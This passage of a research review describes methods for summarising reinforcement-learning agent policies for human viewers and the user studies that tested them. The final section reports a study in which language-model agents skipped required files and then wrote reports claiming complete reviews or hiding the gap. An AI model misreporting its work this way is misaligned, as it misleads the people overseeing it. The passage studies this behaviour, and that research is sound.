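People who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. People who saw critical states also rated the better policy higher on trust, but not significantly. They were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy, so seeing critical states raised trust in general as well as helping people tell the policies apart.

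The main analysis combined people's answers for seven critical situations, and the paper names two of them as ones where the worse policy fails. The result therefore shows that people could tell which policy was worse, but not that they knew where it would fail. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires viewers to know the task and guess correctly which other states the agent treats as critical. Frost and colleagues expected critical states to be uninformative about how an agent would perform from unfamiliar starting points.

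### Interestingness elements

Sequeira and Gervasio, in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to reveal an agent's limitations as well as its strengths. Their program counts how often the agent visited each state, took each action there and moved to each next state. It combines these counts with the agent's value estimates to pick several kinds of moment, which the paper calls interestingness elements.

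| Element | What it selects |
|---|---|
| Frequent or infrequent situations | The states that the agent visited most or least often |
| Certain or uncertain executions | States in which it nearly always took the same action, or spread its choices evenly |
| Maxima or minima | States that it valued at least as highly, or no more highly, than every state that could follow |
| Sequences | The likeliest route from a minimum to a valuable maximum |

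Sequeira and Gervasio measure certainty by the entropy of the agent's past choices, which in their experiment included those made during training. A state may therefore count as uncertain because the agent tried many actions there early in training, even if it has since settled on one. They intended this, since it can reveal what the agent found hard to learn, but a viewer could mistake an old difficulty for a current one.

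The Frogger experiment compared a good player with an overcautious one and one that avoided the river. The 77 participants also judged where each agent needed practice. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of summary, most of which had four clips of about five seconds. The table shows how far people's answers differed from where the agents lost lives (0 is again a perfect match).

| Clips shown | Good player | Overcautious player | River-avoider |
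|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Minima | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Certain | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Uncertain | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Frequent | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Infrequent | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One of each of the six | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Minima and uncertain moments helped people see where the overcautious agent struggled, but gave them a false picture of the good player's weaknesses. Maxima and certain moments had the opposite effect. Combining frequent with infrequent situations worked well for both agents. A summary with one clip of every kind worked worse, and people were least confident after watching it. Sequeira and Gervasio think the mixture confused viewers, and that viewers underestimated the agents because half the clips showed rare or uncertain situations.

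None of the summaries gave an accurate picture of the river-avoider. Sequeira and Gervasio explain that its behaviour was too limited to produce distinct kinds of clip, and that viewers thought it needed practice everywhere when its main difficulty was jumping onto logs. However, their measure counted only the places where an agent lost lives. The river-avoider never entered the river, so it never died there, and a viewer who correctly said it needed practice there would have been marked wrong. The scores for this agent are therefore weak evidence about the clips.

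Which clips worked also depended on the question. After seeing frequent situations, people's judgements of which agents could reach advanced levels closely matched the agents' relative performance (0.00, where lower is closer), but their judgements of which agents needed help did not (0.73). Infrequent situations reversed this pattern, scoring 0.92 and 0.03. Frequent and infrequent situations together scored 0.06 on both questions. A single sequence also did well, at 0.12 and 0.02, and left people the most confident.

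The counts are useful only if states recur. The Frogger agents perceived four features with six possible values each, so they could encounter at most 1,296 states. An agent that works from raw video may never see exactly the same image twice. Sequeira and colleagues adapted several of the measures to neural networks. For example, they calculated certainty from the network's current action probabilities.

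### Landmarks and strategic states

For tasks with a clear goal, a summary can show the stages an agent has to pass through. *TLdR*, by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, calls a fact a policy landmark if it becomes true in every run that reaches the goal under the policy. If an assistant plans a trip to the airport, the landmarks might be reaching the station, then the shuttle stop, the airport and the gate. Some landmarks are specific to the chosen policy. For example, a traveller could reach the airport without a taxi, but if every route in this policy uses one, being in a taxi is a landmark.

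To find landmarks, the program turns the policy into a simplified planning problem. It creates one planning step for each state that the policy can reach. Each step requires the facts of that state, adds every fact that the policy's action might make true, and removes none. Standard planning software then identifies the facts that no solution can avoid. Every fact it finds is a true landmark, though the simplification may miss some. In one set of test problems, the program found about six landmarks for policies that could reach an average of 3,973 states.

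Sreedharan and colleagues also asked people to choose four facts from a list of 13 to summarise a policy. Among the 41 participants who passed a comprehension check, 76.2% of the choices were landmarks, although landmarks made up fewer than half of the facts on each list. This is good evidence that people find landmarks to be natural subgoals. The study did not test whether seeing landmarks helps people predict what an agent will do.

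The method needs a symbolic model of the task, which lists facts and how actions change them, and a policy that lists its action for every reachable state. Few agents that learn from images come with either. The method also fails in tasks with little randomness. If every run follows the same path, every state on it is a landmark and the summary is as long as the run. Every run must pass through a landmark, so a single rare detour can disqualify a fact. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) loosens this requirement by first grouping trajectories by strategy and then looking for states shared by every trajectory in a group.

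*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) finds similar stages without a list of facts. Its method groups states that the policy is likely to move between. From each group it chooses "strategic states" that lie on many of the most likely paths out of the group, keeping them far apart. In a grid world with four rooms, the groups roughly match the rooms and the strategic states are the doorways. HIGHLIGHTS might leave out a doorway, because a wrong step there could delay the agent by only a move or two.

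This method needs the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy, but not action values. Luss and colleagues report that it helped people understand policies in a user study based on predicting behaviour. But in large games they must limit the analysis to states within a fixed number of moves from a starting position, so the result explains what the agent is heading for next rather than summarising the whole policy.

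### Ranking whole trajectories

Clifford F and colleagues score complete runs. For each step, they multiply the range of action values by a second term, and then average the products over the run:

I(τ) = average of [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)] × R(s, a).

Here R(s, a) measures the agent's commitment to its path, not a reward. The most successful version tested measured closeness to the goal by comparing the value of the current state with that of the final state.

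They tested the score on runs collected throughout training, which included good and bad attempts. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five top-ranked runs earned an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. The runs chosen by range alone averaged 117 and lasted until the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed arm as quickly as possible, the improvement was only from 70.0 to 68.8 steps.

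These results show that the score identifies successful runs, but a person deciding whether to trust the lander may learn more from its crashes. Averaging can also hide a decisive moment. If one state in a 300-step run scores 100 and the other 299 score 1, the run averages 1.33 and ranks below a run that scores 2 throughout.

The method needs value estimates. Clifford F and colleagues took these from the part of the agent that learns them, divided continuous states into discrete ones, and stored the estimates in a table. They acknowledge that the method offers less insight into a fully trained agent, because nearly all of its runs are of similar quality. This is a serious limitation for a policy summary, which usually describes a fully trained agent. They also did not test whether people understood agents better after seeing the chosen runs.

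### Summarising a team

A clip of one robot may not show how a team divides its work. An early method, in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), summarized the work of centrally controlled teams. It followed the single most probable course of events and listed which agents completed which tasks. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) covers teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings.

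Their program takes each agent's sequence of completed tasks from one run and merges these sequences into a diagram. Suppose one robot clears a corridor and then helps lift a beam, while another puts out a fire and then helps with the same beam. The diagram has arrows from the corridor and the fire to the beam, and the beam is labelled with the names of both robots. No arrow connects the corridor and the fire, because the records do not show which came first. The program does not need action values, but it must be able to recognise completed tasks from rewards and changes of state.

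In a study with 20 participants, each person answered six questions with this method and six with separate graphs of each agent's behaviour. The study presented the method's diagrams as a table of assignments and a list of rules about order. Participants got significantly more answers right with this method, an average of 4.25 compared with 3.1 for the separate graphs. Of their seven ratings, which included understanding, satisfaction and trust, only completeness was significantly higher for this method. The separate graphs were adapted from a method for single agents and left people to work out any cooperation for themselves, so the study doesn't show how the diagrams compare with a video of the whole team.

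Each diagram describes one run, and runs can vary widely. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one, but in a search-and-rescue simulation with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so none was more frequent than the others. They also combine diagrams to answer questions about when agents perform a task, and mark a condition as uncertain if the records do not determine its order. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the robots worked so independently that all 153 conditions were marked uncertain.

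## Choosing examples by modelling how the viewer learns

HIGHLIGHTS and its alternatives choose clips based only on information about the agent. A second family of methods also uses an assumed model of how the viewer learns, and chooses the examples from which such a learner would best reconstruct the agent's policy.

The idea comes from machine teaching, which looks for a small set of examples that will lead a known kind of learner to a chosen result. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, state the task as choosing a summary T of k state-action pairs to maximise

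ρ(π̂(T, M), π*).

Here π* is the agent's policy and M is the user model, an assumption about how a person generalises from examples. π̂(T, M) is the policy such a person would reconstruct from the summary, and ρ measures how closely it matches the real one. Ideally, a designer would ask a real viewer what they believed after each new example. *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies* (2019), a talk on the same work, notes that this is hard to arrange. A program therefore simulates the viewer instead.

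### Two models of the viewer

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. A viewer who reasons this way watches a clip and rules out any rewards that would have made the agent act differently. To predict what the agent will do in a new situation, the viewer works out which action would be best under the rewards that remain.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a delivery robot that loses one point per step and three points for crossing a patch of mud. The viewer knows that steps lose points but not how mud affects the score. In the first clip, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch, so the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. In the second, a detour would take four extra steps and the robot drives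 through the mud, so the penalty for mud is at most the penalty for four steps.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison of this kind puts a limit on the weights w:

w · (μ_shown − μ_alternative) ≥ 0,

where each μ counts the features that a route collects. The route in the first clip has two extra steps and no mud, and the alternative has one patch of mud and no extra steps, which gives 2w_step − w_mud ≥ 0. Many sets of weights usually satisfy all the limits, but the viewer can still predict correctly wherever they all lead to the same route.

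Under the second user model, imitation learning, the viewer has no notion of a goal. They find the example that most resembles the new situation and expect the same action. Lage and colleagues' version links every pair of states, with stronger links between more similar states, and predicts actions for states outside the summary by spreading the summary's actions along these links. To build the summary, the program repeatedly adds the example that would leave the simulated viewer with the fewest wrong predictions. These examples can be single states, so the summary may look more like a set of captioned stills than a video.

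### An example in which the models need different clips

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross ten new yards. Six are clear, and three have a single patch of mud that takes two extra steps to avoid. The last has two patches side by side. Driving straight on would take the robot through only one of them, but going round both would take four extra steps. So the robot goes round the mud in the three yards with a single patch and drives straight on in the other seven.

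A summary has room for two clips of similar yards, and the viewer must predict whether the robot will turn aside in each of the ten yards. One viewer infers the robot's goals, knowing only that each step carries a penalty. The other predicts that the robot will do what it did in the example with the closest number of patches.

| Clips shown | Viewer who infers goals | Viewer who copies |
|---|---|---|
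| Clear yard and single patch | 9 right, 1 guess | 9 right |
| Single patch and double patch | 10 right | 4 right |
| Clear yard and double patch | 7 right, 3 guesses | 7 right |

The two mud clips are the best choice for the viewer who infers goals, because together they show that the robot's penalty for crossing mud is equivalent to between two and four steps. They are the worst choice for the viewer who copies, because a clear yard looks more like a yard with one patch than a yard with two. This viewer therefore expects the robot to swerve in all six clear yards, even though there is no mud to avoid.

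HIGHLIGHTS would rank both mud clips below a clip of a clear yard. If the robot can only drive straight on or turn aside, the range of action values is 2 in a clear yard, where turning aside wastes two steps, and 1 in each kind of muddy yard. But any robot that avoids wasted steps would behave the same way in a clear yard. The muddy yards show how this robot trades mud against distance because the decision there is close, and a score based on the difference between action values ranks close decisions low.

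### Teaching people a car's driving style

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, applied the goal-inference model to a simulated car on a motorway. Huang went on to lead the critical-states study, and a journal version of the earlier work followed in 2019. The car's objective was a weighted sum of five features, including how close it came to another car and how much it turned. The simulated viewer starts with a prior belief P(θ) about the weights θ and updates it after each clip:

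P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ),

where ξᵢ is the trajectory in clip i, and P(ξᵢ | θ) is how likely the viewer would think that trajectory if the car had weights θ. The program could draw on 21,216 traffic scenes. At each step it added the clip that most increased the viewer's belief in the true weights, and it stopped at ten clips or when no further clip helped.

A viewer who made exact inferences would set P(ξ | θ) to 1 if the trajectory was the best one for those weights, and to 0 otherwise. One clip was enough to teach this viewer, because the program found a scene in which every other set of weights it considered would have made the car drive at least slightly differently. A person could hardly notice such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also modelled approximate viewers. Some of these keep any weights whose best trajectory is close enough to the one in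 the clip. Others never rule weights out, but consider them less likely the further their best trajectory is from the one in the clip. The distance could be a difference in reward, the average gap between the two paths, or whether the car followed the same strategy, such as merging in front of another car rather than behind it.

The researchers then showed real people the clips chosen for each kind of viewer. In each of six new scenes, participants had to pick out the car's trajectory from four options, and their score combined correctness with confidence. The 161 people who passed an attention check did best with clips chosen using the model that kept or discarded weights according to the gap between paths. That model beat exact inference (p = 0.025), but most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. Huang and colleagues used the same data to pick the winning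 model and to test it, which makes its advantage look more certain than it is. The number of clips shown had almost no correlation with performance (0.03).

Another group saw eight scenes drawn at random, and the winning model did not do significantly better than these (p = 0.23). The answers suggested that gaps in the examples were the reason. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to expect it always to merge in front, and they did worse on such scenes than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues then added clips until the summary covered every strategy. With this coverage, the user model did significantly better than random scenes, but only just (p = 0.049), and the result might not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Random clips that covered every strategy did not do significantly better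 than the original random scenes (p = 0.16).

Someone who infers a car's goals should realise that if it merges in front when there is room, it may drop back when there is not. The participants' mistake looks more like copying, and Huang and colleagues suggested that people may partly learn the policy directly.

### When the user model is wrong

Lage and colleagues tested what happens when a summary is made for one kind of viewer and shown to another. They used three environments: a gridworld in which each tile's colour determined its reward, a small Pac-Man game with one ghost, and an HIV treatment simulator in which the agent used six biomarkers to decide whether to give each of two drugs. In simulations, each kind of viewer generally reconstructed the policy best from a summary made for that kind of viewer. One exception was in Pac-Man, where the viewer who infers goals did about equally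 well with either kind of summary.

The table shows the share of unseen states that simulated viewers predicted correctly from the summaries that Lage and colleagues later showed people. They had picked summaries with a clear mismatch effect, so these figures are not typical.

| Environment | Summary made for | Simulated viewer who copies | Simulated viewer who infers goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Copying | 0.63 | 0.20 |
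| Gridworld | Inferring goals | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| HIV | Copying | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| HIV | Inferring goals | 0.76 | 0.91 |

In the human study, 147 people each saw one summary, predicted the agent's action in nine new states, and then described how they had decided. In the HIV task, 78% described copying and only one person described reasoning about goals. People who saw the summary made for copying were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for the other summary and 25% for guessing. In the gridworld, 27% described inferring goals, 15% described copying, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Accuracy was almost the same with both summaries, at 38% and 37%. People who described inferring goals were much more accurate than those who described copying (66% against 27%), but the type of summary made no difference to their accuracy either.

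The HIV result is good evidence that people do not always infer goals. Lage and colleagues suspect that people resort to copying in unfamiliar settings, and it is hard to reason about an agent's goals without knowing what its treatments do. The evidence that the summary should match the viewer is weaker, because the claim held in only one of two environments and each condition used a single summary. In the HIV task, the summary for copying contained 12 separate states, while the summary for inferring goals contained four sequences of three states and so may have shown less variety.

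A designer who does not know how viewers will reason could look for a summary that works under both models. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found in simulations that this is sometimes possible. In Pac-Man, sequences of two states chosen for goal inference also worked better for a copying viewer than longer sequences did. In the HIV simulator, sequences of two or three states worked better for copying viewers than sequences of four. Shorter sequences may have helped because they leave room for more separate situations. In the gridworld, no summary worked well when the user model was wrong.

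Later evidence from small grid worlds favours goal inference. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked 25 people to explain their predictions about two robots. Fifteen reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and two mainly copied earlier examples. Those who reasoned about rewards also predicted more accurately than most of the others. However, the lessons had introduced the robots' costs one trade-off at a time, which may have encouraged this way of thinking.

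### Allowing for what the viewer already believes

Viewers learn little from a clip that shows what they already expected. Lee and colleagues' 2022 method therefore simulates the route a viewer would predict after the earlier clips and looks for a clip that contradicts it. Someone who has just seen the robot avoid mud may expect it to do so even if the detour takes four steps, so a clip of it driving through the mud is informative. In a user study, this method improved participants' predictions on difficult tests but made them worse on easy ones.

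Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) suggest in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* that the earlier lesson may have advanced before people had grasped the basics. Their new version tests viewers during the lesson. The program tracks many beliefs the viewer might hold about the reward weights and updates the probability of each after every clip and every answer. When a viewer makes a mistake, the program shows the correct route, another clip on the same point and another test.

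Lee and colleagues compared this with a fixed set of clips in a study with 204 participants. They measured regret, the reward that a robot would lose by following the participant's predicted route instead of the best one. Average regret was 43% lower with the full teaching loop than with the fixed clips (0.24 versus 0.42, p = 0.027). Most of the improvement came from the harder of two tasks. A third group, which received tests and corrections but no extra clips, did not differ significantly from either of the others. All three groups rated their own understanding similarly, so here too people were poor judges of how much they had learned.

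Some viewers already have expectations about the robot. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, quiz the viewer first. Their program has a list of policies that the viewer might believe the robot follows, and it asks about the states where the answer will best reveal which one the viewer believes. It then chooses clips to move that person towards the real policy. Qian and colleagues report that simulations and a controlled study with 30 people supported this kind of personalisation. The list must include the real policy, and the program can recognise a viewer's misconceptions only if they are also on the list.

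Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein avoid such a list in a chapter of *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They represent the viewer's belief as a probability distribution over all possible reward functions R, and assume that the viewer expects better actions to be more likely:

P(a | s, R) ∝ e^(αQ(s, a)),

where Q is the action value under R, and a larger α means that the viewer expects fewer mistakes. The program draws samples from the viewer's belief and scores each possible example by

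P(a | s, R*) ÷ average of P(a | s, Rᵢ),

where R* is the agent's true reward function and the Rᵢ are the samples. If an action has a probability of 0.9 under the true rewards and the viewer also gives it 0.9, the score is 1. If the viewer gives it only 0.3, the score is 3. A planning algorithm then looks for a sequence of actions with a high total score, so the summary concentrates on places where the agent will surprise the viewer.

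Choudhury and colleagues report that simulated viewers inferred the rewards more accurately from these demonstrations than from those of baseline methods, and derived policies that lost less reward. They illustrate the method with a gridworld containing three goals of different value. They had not yet compared it with other machine-teaching methods or tested it on people.

### Gains and costs compared with importance scores

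Machine teaching chooses clips to help viewers predict the agent in situations they have not seen, which is what many users need. It also avoids repetition without a separate diversity rule, because a second clip that teaches the same lesson does not improve the simulated viewer's predictions. But Huang and colleagues compared their clips with random scenes, and Lage and colleagues compared two user models with each other. Neither experiment included HIGHLIGHTS, so neither shows that modelling the viewer works better in practice than picking important moments.

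The main drawback is that the user model may be wrong. Even a model with the right kind of reasoning can be wrong about what people notice. In Lage and colleagues' gridworld, some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to the colours of tiles. In the HIV task, simulated viewers with matching summaries got 67% to 78% of the test states right, far more than people did. An importance score involves no prediction about the viewer, so it cannot fail in this way, but it also gives the viewer no help in generalising.

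The goal-inference methods also assume that the agent pursues its goals competently. Suppose a car brakes late in heavy rain because its neural network misjudges distances. A viewer who has correctly learned that the car puts safety first will expect it to brake in time. Imitation learning does not depend on this assumption, but a viewer who learns this way will expect the late braking only if the summary shows an example.

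## Adding saliency maps, reward bars and text to the clips

Even when a program chooses clips well, viewers still have to guess the agent's reasons. Researchers have tried to supply those reasons by laying saliency maps over the clips, drawing reward bars beside them, or replacing the clips with text written by a language model.

### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map is an overlay that marks the parts of an image that most affected the agent's decision. Saulières sorts the methods for making one into three groups. Perturbation methods alter part of the image and measure how the agent's output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. Attention methods display how much weight a component of the network gives each part of the image.

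A simple perturbation score for one feature of the scene is

Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a),

where a is the action the agent took and s′ is the same state without the feature. Suppose the motorway car changes lane behind a lorry, with action values of 10 for changing lane and 4 for staying. If the program erases the lorry, the values become 10 and 11. If it instead erases a sign showing that the destination is close, they become 5 and −1. The score is 0 for the lorry and 5 for the sign, yet only the lorry affects which action is better.

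Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, correct this by looking at the value of the chosen action relative to the others:

P(s, a) = e^Q(s, a) ÷ sum of e^Q(s, b) over all actions b.

Erasing the lorry lowers this share from 0.998 to 0.27 for the lane change, and erasing the sign leaves it unchanged. The method also gives a feature a lower score if removing it changes how the remaining actions compare. In chess, for example, it lowers the score of a pawn whose removal would only make a different move more attractive.

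Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, some with a map of the pieces that mattered to a chess program's move. Players solved 57% of puzzles without a map, 72% with maps made by the paper's new method, and 41% and 25% with maps made by two earlier methods. The paper's text describes the 25% maps as marginally better than no map, but its own figures contradict this. The puzzles tested whether a map helped players find a good move, not whether it helped them understand the program. Still, all the maps explained moves by the same program, and players did worse with two of the three kinds than with no map.

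### Testing maps and clip selection separately

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of choosing better clips separately from the effect of adding saliency maps. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned from the normal game score, another earned points only for eating power pills, and the third received an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it. Each of 133 participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or random clips, with or without green saliency maps. The researchers made ten sets of random clips so that the result would not depend on one unusually good or bad set.

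For these agents, Huber and colleagues changed HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to score each state by the gap between the best and second-best action values, instead of the best and lowest. The agents chose among nine joystick commands, several of which had the same effect, and two of the agents hardly used some commands, so the lowest value could be arbitrary.

The saliency maps come from relevance propagation, which starts with the value of the chosen action and passes it backwards through the network as relevance. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If a neuron with a relevance of 10 received contributions of 6, 2 and −1, the first two contributors get 7.5 and 2.5 and the third gets nothing. The version used for these maps passes everything to the largest contributor in some of the layers that process the image, which leaves fewer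 areas highlighted.

Participants chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in their own words. They then picked the better player from each pair of agents. The object score is the points for correct objects minus the points for wrong ones, summed over the three agents.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Correct choices between agents | Object score |
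|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Without saliency maps, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did significantly better than those who saw random clips, both at choosing agents (p = 0.014) and at naming objects (p = 0.008). With maps, the advantage was significant only for naming objects. Adding maps did not significantly improve either measure. The closest result was for choosing between agents among people who saw random clips (p = 0.062). People with random clips scored lower at naming objects if they had maps, though the researchers had tested only for an improvement.

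The written descriptions offer slightly more support for maps. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those with maps scored 2.13 and those without scored 1.50 (p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from people noting that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man. But the maps highlighted that area and the marking scheme counted that answer as correct, so the gain may show only that people read the maps. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true account of the agents' reasoning to mark answers against.

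Many participants seem to have ignored the saliency maps. Fewer than a third of their justifications on the strategy task mentioned the green highlighting, and some people found it hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, people misread highlighting spread across the screen as a sign that the agent was considering more information, when the agent had not yet learned which information mattered. Seventeen participants with training in AI appeared to compare agents better with maps than without, but they were divided among four groups, so there were too few of them for the result to be reliable.

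Huber and colleagues also checked whether the maps reflected what the agent had learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and watched how the maps changed. The maps did depend on the learned weights, but not enough on those in the final layers, which turn the processed image into a value for each action. The map for Pac-Man moving left could therefore look much like the map for moving right in the same situation.

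### How reward bars are made

Reward bars explain a choice by the rewards the agent expects from it. An ordinary action value combines all of these in one number. Reward decomposition keeps them apart:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a),

with one part for each of n kinds of reward. The agent learns the parts during training and picks the action with the highest total. In a neural network, the parts can share the early layers and have separate output layers. A chart then shows each part as a bar.

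Suppose the motorway car earns separate rewards for speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane, and comes up behind a lorry.

| Action | Speed | Keeping right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Stay behind | 1 | 21 | 22 |

The car overtakes because the speed reward is five points higher for overtaking than for staying behind. The reward for keeping right has the tallest bar, but it is just one point higher for staying behind. The viewer has to compare the bars for both actions to see this, because the bars for overtaking alone would make keeping right look like the main reason for the car's choice.

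The reward bars add up to the numbers the agent uses to choose its actions. Many saliency maps come from a separate calculation made after the agent has finished training. They depend on the researcher's choices, such as how to blur the image or how to divide relevance among neurons, and they may not reflect how the network reached its decision. The designer also chooses which kinds of reward the bars separate, but the agent then learns and acts using that division.

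Reward bars and saliency maps do not show outcomes. A speed bar of 6 is a prediction that may turn out wrong, for example if another car pulls out and blocks the road. The bar for staying behind is also a prediction, for an action the agent did not take. Because it does not show what would have followed, some researchers have combined bars with clips of alternative outcomes. A saliency map made by erasing the lorry shows how the agent's output would change at that instant, but not how the rest of the journey would go.

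### Testing bars and clip selection separately

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested reward bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using a motorway simulator and Pac-Man. They again compared two ways of selecting clips, each with and without the added explanation. Because the bars change from moment to moment, the groups with bars saw still images of the selected states, while the other groups saw short videos around the same kinds of states. Each summary covered eight states on the motorway and five in Pac-Man.

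The motorway agents earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. The "Fast and Furious" agent, for example, received 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. Each Pac-Man agent valued either normal pills, power pills or edible ghosts most. Participants had to say which of two rewards each agent valued more, or whether it valued them equally. After exclusions, 127 people took part in the motorway study and 159 in the Pac-Man study.

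In both studies, people shown reward bars ranked the agents' priorities significantly better than those shown videos, however the program chose the states. The evidence was stronger in Pac-Man (p < 0.001 for each comparison) than on the motorway (p between 0.014 and 0.018). HIGHLIGHTS videos led to significantly better rankings than random videos only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). Among people shown bars, choosing the states with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall.

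The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. The table shows how often people got two such cases right.

| What people saw | "Fast and Furious" | Pac-Man agent that preferred ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random videos | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with bars | 55% | 31% |

For the Pac-Man agent, HIGHLIGHTS videos worked as well as HIGHLIGHTS states with reward bars, so the bars added almost nothing. Septon and colleagues picked out these examples after finding no overall benefit from combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars, and the margins of error are wide.

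The researchers point out that bars suited this task especially well, because participants had to identify which reward an agent put first and the bars showed the expected amount of each. The results are good evidence that people can read the bars, but weaker evidence that bars would help someone predict the agent's next move or choose between agents. People with bars answered more accurately than people with HIGHLIGHTS videos, but felt no more confident or satisfied.

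The bars left out some information. The motorway agents lost 3 points for a crash and could earn nothing afterwards, but the bars showed only the three positive rewards. Viewers could not see separately how much the risk of a crash affected an agent's choices. In Pac-Man, people saw bars only for the action the agent chose, so they could not compare them with bars for the other actions.

What a reward bar shows also depends on how the agent learned the parts. Septon and colleagues say they updated each part individually. If that means each part assumed the next action that was best for its own kind of reward, a bar shows what the agent could earn by pursuing that reward alone. In practice the agent may collect less, because it has to compromise among several rewards.

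### Summaries written by a language model

Text can describe a pattern that runs through many episodes, which a handful of clips cannot. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents the final version of SySLLM, which uses a language model to write such a description. It first turns the record of each episode into words. In a grid world, rules convert each observation into a caption, such as a note that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left, and each action into a phrase such as "pick up the key". The program stores the captions in order, with the rewards and the episode number.

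The program then gives these captions to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, with a description of the task and instructions to write a short summary. For most agents, the captions covered 50 episodes. If the captions are too long for the model to process at once, it summarises them in batches and then summarises the summaries. The program generates several candidate summaries and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It picks the candidate whose distance from the average is in the middle of the range, as a compromise between general statements and specific details. This step compares the candidates only with each other, so it would not remove a false statement that most of them share.

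To check for fabrication, Admoni and colleagues recruited graduate students who trained reinforcement learning agents themselves. These experts watched about two minutes of each agent's play and wrote their own summaries. The researchers split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, giving half a point for a partial match. The model's summaries covered 84% of what the experts had written. The experts then judged the claims they had not made, and the model's claims received 84% of the possible points for correctness. All the experts rejected a claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls".

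This is reasonable evidence that most of the text described behaviour a knowledgeable person would also see, but weaker evidence that it gave the right reasons for that behaviour. The experts worked from a video, so they could confirm that an agent turned towards the nearest key, but they had to guess why, as the language model did. If both made the same plausible guess, it would count as correct.

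In the user study, 192 people watched two minutes of an agent's play and then rated a text summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of the same agent. Most of them (75.5%) judged the text the better guide to the agent's behaviour. They then received one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three short videos, each showing a different agent. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three agents, although people with text were significantly more confident for one agent (p = 0.0008).

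Part of the text's appeal was that it seemed to give reasons. One participant had noticed the agent turning corners apparently at random and wrote, "The summary explains why." In the 2025 version of the paper, Admoni and colleagues quote another who had learned about "strategies and code that the agent is using" from the text, including a rule to turn right at walls. Nobody had written such a rule; the agent had learned by trial and error, and the language model had described its movements as if it were following one.

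### Reports on the work of language-model agents

Language-model agents use tools such as a file editor to write software or do research, and they leave long logs that few users read in full. Many finish by writing the user a report. The agent describes its own work in this report, whereas in SySLLM one model describes another agent.

In interviews cited by *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), 17 developers said they oversaw agents with spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. Someone who works this way can easily miss an error in the report.

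*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested for omissions that matter by giving agents review tasks with a list of required files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one of these files entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. In runs with such false claims, agents were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted than in runs where they opened every file.

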